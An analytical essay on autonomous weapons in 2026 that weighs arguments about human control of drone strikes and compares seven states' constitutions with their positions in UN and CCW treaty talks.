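An operator had apparently chosen the petrol station, and the drone was supposed to pick a target there, such as a propane tank. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

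CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's progress, stating that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement sets a higher standard, under which a drone receives only a goal and works out its own route, search and method of attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone needed a person to choose its destination, but it fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. On this evidence, small numbers of fully autonomous drones had reached combat by the summer of 2026, while people still picked the targets for most drones.

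### The Pentagon's bet on speed

Hegseth adopted much of this argument in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, which also introduced the "any lawful use" clause. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

He did not explain what he meant by "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend, but he may have meant that offices had not yet agreed on a plan. He did not estimate either risk. His sentence also covers both software that orders spare parts and software that selects targets, although the balance of risks must differ between them.

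The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. It also creates Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, this power could extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons, although Directive 3000.09 allows only the deputy secretary to waive that review. The board could not waive the review if Congress had written it into law. The strategy's public text mentions neither the directive nor human judgment.

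On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as drawing the lesson from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars and that a force needs a system built to adapt. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office, started with $225 million in late 2025, and CSIS puts the 2027 budget request at about $54 billion.

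The team preparing the command is due to send President Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the headquarters operating by 1 October. It plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. Vincent reports that the team's leaders wrote in a memo of 30 November that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and adapt them in use, but it does not specify whether a person must approve attacks. So the command shows that the Pentagon expects large numbers and fast adaptation to decide wars, but not that it has decided to do without operators.

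### How well the premises hold

The importance of speed varies widely from one engagement to another. A propeller-driven Shahed drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so it travels 500 metres while an operator takes ten seconds to approve an interception. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 17 kilometres in the same time. There is usually time for a human to approve an interception of the drone, but the same delay may be fatal against the missile. Attacks on bunkers, depots or parked vehicles seldom depend on seconds.

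The premise about jamming is the strongest, but armies can get around jamming while keeping a person in control. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag. An operator who sees the target early enough can also lock the drone on to it before the link fails. Neither method helps much with a drone that must search for mobile launchers far behind the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, gave another reason to prepare for more autonomy in an interview reported in dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He said that Russia could not yet stop Ukraine's medium-range strikes but would eventually learn to, and that Ukraine would then need something new.

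Russia has used autonomous drones against a city, and Chinese planners are preparing for "intelligentized" war. But a rival's use of a weapon does not prove that the weapon works well or that copying it is the best response. A state might gain more from better jamming-resistant links, or from interceptors that attack only other drones. CSIS rightly warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because an army that never tests autonomy cannot learn where it fails. But CSIS recommends that American forces start experimenting on their own training grounds, which they could do without changing any rule on human approval in combat.

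If both sides removed human approval, each might lose the advantage it expected and still face the added danger. Both would then be better off agreeing to keep human approval. But such an agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by examining a drone whether its owner requires approval. A government that expects cheating therefore has some reason to prepare for full autonomy, even if it would prefer that nobody used it.

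The premises justify exceptions to human approval when a response is needed within seconds or communication links fail, but they do not show that an army should drop the requirement elsewhere. The general claim that a fixed requirement for human control loses wars also remains untested. Ukraine has fought a larger enemy since 2022 while people chose the targets of nearly all its drones.

### When less control costs battles

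An unreliable weapon can waste an attack or hit its own side. Suppose a swarm searches an area with 100 enemy vehicles and 900 others, some of them friendly. Its software recognises 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of the rest for enemies. The swarm would attack 90 enemy vehicles and 45 others, so a third of its attacks would be mistakes, even though the error rate sounds low. Enemy decoys could make the result much worse.

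Real systems have failed in similar ways. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. Some of the Russian AI drones sent against Zaporizhzhia did not explode, and UNITED24 Media's *AI Arms Race* mentions reports of unreliable autonomous guidance in Russia's Lancet-3. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* says that drone-training protocols in Ukraine now treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, which raises the risk to friendly troops as well as to civilians and the wounded.

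Proponents can reply that people also make mistakes and that machines improve with use. That is a reason to test people and machines against each other before relying on either. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that NSPM-11 treats speed and safety as processes that can run in parallel, rather than making weapons pass one stage before the next. This may work for software that engineers can correct after a failed exercise, but a commander who discovers the fault in battle will have lost the drones before anyone can fix it.

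Speed can also start a fight that neither government wants. If two navies' drones patrol the same strait with orders to return fire, one drone might mistake a flare for a missile and shoot. The other side's drones would fire back, and within a minute both navies could lose a great deal of equipment and perhaps some sailors, before either government knew why. In a wargame that the American research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence, but the mechanism is simple. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, adds that once one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences.

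The danger that an automated weapon will start a war depends on what it is allowed to attack. A ship's gun that destroys only incoming missiles is very unlikely to start one, and waiting for human approval might slow the defence enough to tempt an enemy to strike first. Drones that may fire across a border or at crewed ships are far riskier. A government could reasonably automate the gun but require a person to approve the drones' first shot.

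### Control before launch

If a commander sets limits before launch, the drone needs no link, which eases many disputes about speed and jamming. Most of the doctrines discussed so far could accept such limits. Mako wants the Pentagon to go further and spell out when commanders may and may not take people out of the loop, because units under jamming may otherwise decide for themselves.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks such control becomes an illusion once a drone is jammed. Its developers have trained it to recognise a category of target, but nobody has seen the particular object it will attack or who is standing beside it. The Zaporizhzhia drone supports his objection, since it killed three people even though its operators had limited it to a single petrol station. But they had sent it where civilians were likely to be, and a piloted drone sent there could have killed them too. Limits set in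 advance protect civilians only if the commander has good reason to think that few or none will be there when the drone arrives.

### Allies and legitimacy

An army that uses autonomous weapons to act faster may lose the cooperation of its allies. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warned that allies with different ethical standards might not authorise their forces to operate together, or might think that others were not taking an equal share of the risk. Her study covered military AI in general and excluded autonomous weapons, but the problem would probably be worse for weapons that some allies consider unlawful. For example, a Dutch officer might refuse to pass on a location if an American drone swarm would use it to hunt people without human approval.

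Past disagreements suggest that allies would restrict cooperation without ending it. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions bans its members from using them but lets members fight alongside states that still do. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied the report. The need to work with allies can also favour looser control, and Japanese officials worry about being too slow to work with American forces.

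Legitimacy can have military value as well. Ukraine depends on money and weapons from foreign governments that answer to voters. If one of its drones killed civilians, Ukraine could lose support that no gain in speed would replace. Mako points out that drones without a link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes violations easier to deny. Missing records would also make it harder for an army falsely accused of a massacre to clear itself.

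How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test appeared in June 2026, but Britain still signed its agreement in August to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Foreign governments may tolerate a lot from a country under invasion, especially when the reported victims are enemy soldiers.

### Objections that do not depend on winning

The objections about reliability, escalation, allies and legitimacy rest on the premise that advantage should decide, and concern only which policy provides it. Someone who opposes a drone for these reasons alone should therefore support it once it works well, escalation is under control and allies agree. The case for control before launch can also rest on advantage, since such control is meant to keep most of the speed at less risk.

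Critics who argue from rights reject military advantage as the standard for judging autonomous weapons. German critics hold that a machine that selects a person to kill violates that person's dignity. If they are right, it does so even when it wins the battle. Sparrow's demand that someone fairly bear responsibility for each death does not depend on the result either. Evidence about jammed communications links therefore does not answer these arguments, though proponents of autonomy may have other good answers.

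Humanitarian law also limits what advantage can justify. Its rules already take military necessity into account, for example by weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so a commander cannot invoke necessity to justify breaking them. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg held that armies must obey the law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". But no rule expressly requires a person to approve each attack. Where several ways of controlling a weapon are lawful, humanitarian law lets a state choose the most effective.

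### Defending a constitutional state

Some supporters of looser control answer the rights-based arguments on constitutional grounds. Rights need courts, elections and a government that obeys the law, and an invader may abolish all of these. They argue that if a democracy can survive only by letting drones choose targets, using such drones protects the constitution.

Ukraine is the obvious case. Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026), says that AI helps his country hold territory against a larger and richer enemy and reduces the risk to its soldiers. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This is a prediction, and it does not show that a country would be right to do so. Hoskins also dismissed the human in the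 loop as an illusion, because he thinks operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a political community may break even basic rules of war in a "supreme emergency", when defeat is both imminent and catastrophic. His example was Britain's bombing of German cities in the early 1940s, which he thought defensible only while Britain had no other way to resist a Nazi victory. If that argument can excuse attacks on civilians, it can more easily excuse letting a drone choose among enemy soldiers.

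The exception's conditions are strict, however, and a constitution may not recognise it at all. Article 64 of Ukraine's constitution allows martial law to restrict many rights but exempts the rights to life and to respect for dignity. The state's survival therefore cannot automatically override every right the constitution protects, although Ukraine may still kill invaders and the article does not establish that a person must select each one. Germany's Constitutional Court left a similar question open in 2006, when it confined its judgment on hijacked aircraft to situations short of an attack on the state's existence.

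The argument is much weaker for a country that is not fighting for survival. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which applies emergency standards without requiring anyone to show that an emergency exists. Any government can claim that its survival is at stake, as Russia's regularly does. A constitutional state that wants to rely on the exception should at least let parliament or a court decide when it begins and ends.

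After more than four years of full-scale war, Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. Some soldiers agree with the rule. A drone pilot in a territorial defence brigade, quoted by War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, accepts AI guidance only after a human has identified the threat. Kokhanovskyy wants the ministry to change the rule, but the battery of 64 interceptor drones he is building still needs a person for the last step, Small Wars Journal reports.

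## Whether constitutions or strategic interests explain national positions

A government can cite its constitution or its military needs without either having shaped its policy. Its record at the United Nations is a useful check, because diplomats there have to accept or reject specific wording. If constitutions explain national positions, states with similar constitutions should take similar positions, and a state's position should not change while its constitution stays the same. If strategic interests explain them, states that build autonomous weapons or expect to need them should resist binding limits, regardless of their constitutions.

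### The consensus rule and the two-tier proposal

States hold most of their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties. Separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and the parties adopted the most recent one in 2003. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The United States or Russia could therefore let other states adopt one without joining it, but both have reasons to block it. If a hundred states outlawed a weapon, its users might find it harder to buy parts, station it in allied countries or publicly justify an attack.

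Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that nobody can use without breaking humanitarian law, such as a drone that attacks any warm body in a city for a week. A drone that attacks tanks in an empty valley for an hour would instead be regulated. Rules might limit its targets, area and operating time, and require a crew that understands it. These regulations would probably add more to existing law than the ban, which largely restates it.

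### Four votes in New York

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Austria introduced the first in 2023, and a new one has followed each year. The counts below come from the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does.

In 2023 the committee voted 164 to 5 in favour, with 8 abstentions; Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. In 2024 the vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Israel and the United States joined those three. On 29 October 2026 it was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the same five states voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold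 writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

The resolutions became more demanding over these years. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, whereas the 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", though it did not require the instrument to be binding. Three weeks later the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. About a third of UN members are outside the CCW, which may account for part of the gap between this count and the vote for the resolution. The rest of the gap suggests that many governments will vote for negotiations as long as the resulting instrument does not have to be binding.

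### The joint statement and the experts' report

In September 2025 a group of states told the CCW's expert group that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Some sources count 39 states and others 42. Both figures are probably right, because the Lieber Institute counts only parties to the CCW, and the higher figure seems to include three states that are not parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that over 70 states, 66 of them parties, were ready to negotiate.

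The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats still doubted that day that the group would agree on anything, because of American and Russian opposition. The group then adopted a report by consensus. Governments gave their views of the report a week later, in a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

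They had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for "control and human judgment" in complying with the law, and on measures to reduce risk and keep people responsible. The phrase combines "control," the European term, with "human judgment," the American one. Italy noted that people can exercise this control directly or indirectly, so a commander could probably meet the requirement just by setting limits before launch.

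Brazil complained that the final text omitted the references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in every earlier draft. It also no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Germany had wanted more too, but called the text an excellent result. Russia repeated that each state should choose its own forms of control.

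Germany, Japan, the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia all spoke at that meeting, and none of them appealed to its constitution. This is only weak evidence that constitutions don't explain their positions, since diplomats seldom cite domestic law to foreigners. But the German and Japanese defence ministries' AI rules also barely mention a constitution.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

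The experts left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol.

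Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates carried on informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the final nights. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". By about two on Saturday morning, the treaty's supporters had given up "protocol" and offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. At about half past four, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

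The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the group may recommend a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will choose between them only after the drafting is over, when Russia or the United States could still veto a binding protocol.

Under the new mandate, the experts can draft an instrument, whereas previously they could formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called this a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

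Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of the binding protocol it had previously supported.

### Seven states side by side

The table compares each state's constitution with its general rule on human control of conventional weapons and its position on a treaty.

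| State | Constitutional feature | Formula for control | Legal rank of the rule | Who can change it | Treaty position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Inviolable dignity; Bundestag consent to armed deployments | Meaningful human control, varying with weapon and situation | Ministry regulation | Defence ministry | Ready to negotiate since 2025; accepted less than a protocol in 2026 |
| Japan | Renunciation of war; minimum necessary force | Human involvement with appropriate judgment | Ministry guideline | Defence ministry | "Effective rules", not necessarily binding |
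| United States | President commands; Congress funds and regulates the forces | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Pentagon directive | Pentagon leaders, on the president's orders if he gives any | Voluntary guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Ministers use the royal prerogative; no legal duty to hold a vote | Context-appropriate human involvement | Ministry policy | Defence ministry | More talks in the CCW; resists binding rules |
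| France | President commands; parliament votes after four months | No weapon wholly outside human control and the chain of command | Government policy | President and ministers | Ready to negotiate since 2025; proposed a hybrid text in 2026 |
| China | One chairman heads the party and state military commissions | Human control, with a ban only on weapons that meet five criteria | Government policy papers | Party leadership and military commission | A treaty when conditions are "ripe" |
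| Russia | President commands; upper house consents to use abroad | Human control by methods each state chooses | Defence ministry concept | President and defence ministry | No new binding rules |

In all seven states, the executive wrote the rule on human control and can change it without a vote in parliament. Because the rules have the same legal rank, rank cannot explain why the states' treaty positions differ. Congress may put the American rule into statute, but a statute on human judgment would not oblige the president to support a treaty.

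### Unlike constitutions and similar votes

Courts and the legislature can constrain an American president far more than a Russian one. Yet the United States and Russia both voted against the last two resolutions and worked to weaken the Geneva mandate. Both have large arms industries and want the freedom to develop autonomous weapons, so strategic interests explain their positions much better than constitutions do.

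Neither its constitution nor its strategic rivalry fully explains the position of the United States, which voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but changed its position in 2025. Its constitution was the same, its rivalry with China had not eased, and the Pentagon was still using the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. The resolutions had become more demanding, but the obvious change was that Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden, and the two presidents evidently judged the country's interests differently. The Constitution leaves such votes to the president, which helps to explain how quickly the position could change, but not why it changed in that direction.

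Another part of the Constitution, the requirement that two thirds of the Senate consent to a treaty, probably does not explain the American preference for voluntary guidelines, which a president can accept alone. The Senate has consented to all five of the CCW's existing protocols. Russia's president has no comparable difficulty getting treaties ratified, yet Russia opposes a new treaty more firmly than the United States does.

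### Germany compared with Britain and Japan

Comparing Germany with Britain supports the constitutional explanation better than comparing any other two countries. Both are NATO allies with large arms industries, and both regard Russia as a threat. But Britain has no entrenched equivalent of Germany's guarantee of dignity or its parliamentary reservation. Germany joined the 2025 statement, and Britain did not.

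France weakens the constitutional explanation, since its president can start a war without a vote, yet it sided with Germany. New Zealand weakens the explanation further. Like Britain, it has no single written constitution, and its ministers can send troops abroad without a parliamentary vote. It also shares intelligence closely with Washington. If these constitutional arrangements led governments to resist a treaty, New Zealand should have resisted too, but it was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol.

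The constitution also does not easily explain the timing of German policy. Article 1 has been in force since 1949, but Germany came to support a binding protocol only in 2024 and accepted something weaker two years later. An unchanged constitution can make a position more likely, but something else must explain why the position changes.

After their defeat in 1945, Germany and Japan both adopted constitutions meant to restrain military power. Both rely on American protection and are short of soldiers. The text of Article 9 of Japan's constitution is far more restrictive than anything in Germany's Basic Law, but Japan resisted binding rules in Geneva. At the September meeting, it called for rules that "can command consensus" and for a balance between humanitarian and security considerations. It also has reason to avoid a treaty that China, North Korea and Russia would not join.

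A defender of the constitutional explanation could answer that Article 9 is the wrong kind of clause, because it limits the purposes of force without giving rights to the people a weapon targets. On this view, a state supports a treaty if its constitution guarantees dignity and its courts can enforce the guarantee. This version fits Germany and explains why Russia's dignity clause has no effect. But Austria is the most persistent advocate of a treaty, and the text of its constitution contains no general guarantee of human dignity. Many Baltic and Central European constitutions protect dignity, yet the Lieber Institute finds that several NATO members in these regions prefer a flexible standard and existing law. Their nearness to Russia seems to explain this preference better than their constitutions do.

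### Austria and Costa Rica

Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February 2023 at which Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding instrument. Austria brought together more than 140 states in Vienna in April 2024. Both countries have constitutional limits on military power. Costa Rica's 1949 constitution abolished the army as a permanent institution. A 1955 constitutional law commits Austria to permanent neutrality and bars it from joining military alliances.

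Costa Rica's and Austria's support for a treaty is consistent with both their constitutions and their strategic interests. Costa Rica would give up no weapons under a treaty, and Austria very few. A small state outside any alliance also gains from rules that restrain larger ones. These two cases therefore cannot show whether constitutions or interests matter more.

The constitutions of Costa Rica and Japan both appear to rule out a standing army, but only Costa Rica goes without one, and Japan resists the binding rules on military AI that Costa Rica demands. Their positions match their military forces and the threats they face more closely than what their constitutions say about armies.

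Austria and Costa Rica had also led the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a Costa Rican diplomat chaired the negotiations. By the time autonomous weapons became an urgent issue, both foreign ministries had people who knew how to build a majority for a disarmament treaty. Explanations based on constitutions or military advantage do not fully account for this experience.

### Alliances, arms makers and history

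Many of the states that resisted binding rules, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Israel, have close military ties with the United States. These ties give them a reason not to outlaw weapons that American forces may use when fighting alongside them. But Belgium, which hosts NATO's headquarters, helped lead the campaign for a protocol. An alliance may therefore make it harder for a government to support a treaty, but it does not rule out that support.

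The arms industry alone does not explain national positions either. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes the opponents as big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. France and Germany are big producers too. They and Spain have been developing a combat aircraft that would fly with highly autonomous drones, and Britain, Japan and Italy plan a similar system. Britain and Japan resist binding rules, but Italy spoke in September of negotiating a future instrument, so partners in a weapons project do not necessarily take the same position.

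A country's position probably depends more on how much a proposed ban would cost its manufacturers than on how large they are. France and China define the weapons they would ban so narrowly that both can look cooperative while giving up little. The strategic explanation predicts this approach as readily as Russia's open refusal.

History complicates both explanations because it can shape a country's constitution as well as its foreign policy. Germans wrote their constitution's guarantee of dignity after the Nazi dictatorship, and the same past makes many of them wary of military force. With a different constitution but the same memories, Germany might still support limits on autonomous weapons. The comparison with Japan suggests that memory of defeat is not enough to produce such support either, at least in a country with more dangerous neighbours.

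### Reasons chosen after the fact

Sceptics can object that governments decide what they want and then look for a constitutional reason. The Trump administration's appeal to the "constitutional chain of command" fits this description, since it supported demands the Pentagon had already made of Anthropic. The French ethics committee did derive a limit from France's constitution, but that limit required the armed forces to give up almost nothing.

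A constitutional explanation for a government's position is more credible when the constitution makes the government do something it would rather avoid. The German Constitutional Court's rulings on deployments and hijacked aircraft show that a constitution can override what a government considers necessary for security. But those rulings concern who may order force and whom the state may sacrifice, and no court in the seven states has yet ruled that a person must select each target.

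The same suspicion applies to strategic explanations, because almost any vote can be explained as self-interest afterwards. Germany's support for a treaty can be read as an attempt to restrain Russia, and its acceptance of a weaker text as an attempt to keep its own options open. The strategic account is testable only if it specifies the interest in advance, for example by predicting that states will resist rules banning weapons they plan to buy. That prediction fits the United States, Russia, France and China well. It fits the United States less well in 2023 and 2024, although supporting those early resolutions required it to give up very little.

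### How much seven states can prove

Five of the seven states are nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council, so they are far from typical. The seven states' positions are also not independent, since Germany and France coordinate through the EU, and Britain and Japan pay close attention to the United States. Five possible causes (constitution, threat, alliances, industry and history) could combine in 32 ways even if each were simply present or absent, and seven states can illustrate at most seven of those combinations.

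A sample like this can refute a general claim. New Zealand shows that a British type of constitution does not commit a state to opposing a treaty, and Japan shows that a pacifist constitution does not commit a state to supporting one. But the sample cannot measure how much a constitution contributes when other causes favor the same position. It is also better evidence about diplomacy than about conduct in war, since a state can vote for a ban while its forces loosen their rules, or vote against one and keep a person in charge of every strike.

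Changes within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, because much else stays the same. If Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a person must select every human target, and the government then insisted on a binding ban in 2028 despite its military's objections, that position would be hard to explain by strategic interests alone. If Japan amended Article 9 and kept asking for the same non-binding rules, that would suggest more strongly that the article had never determined its position.
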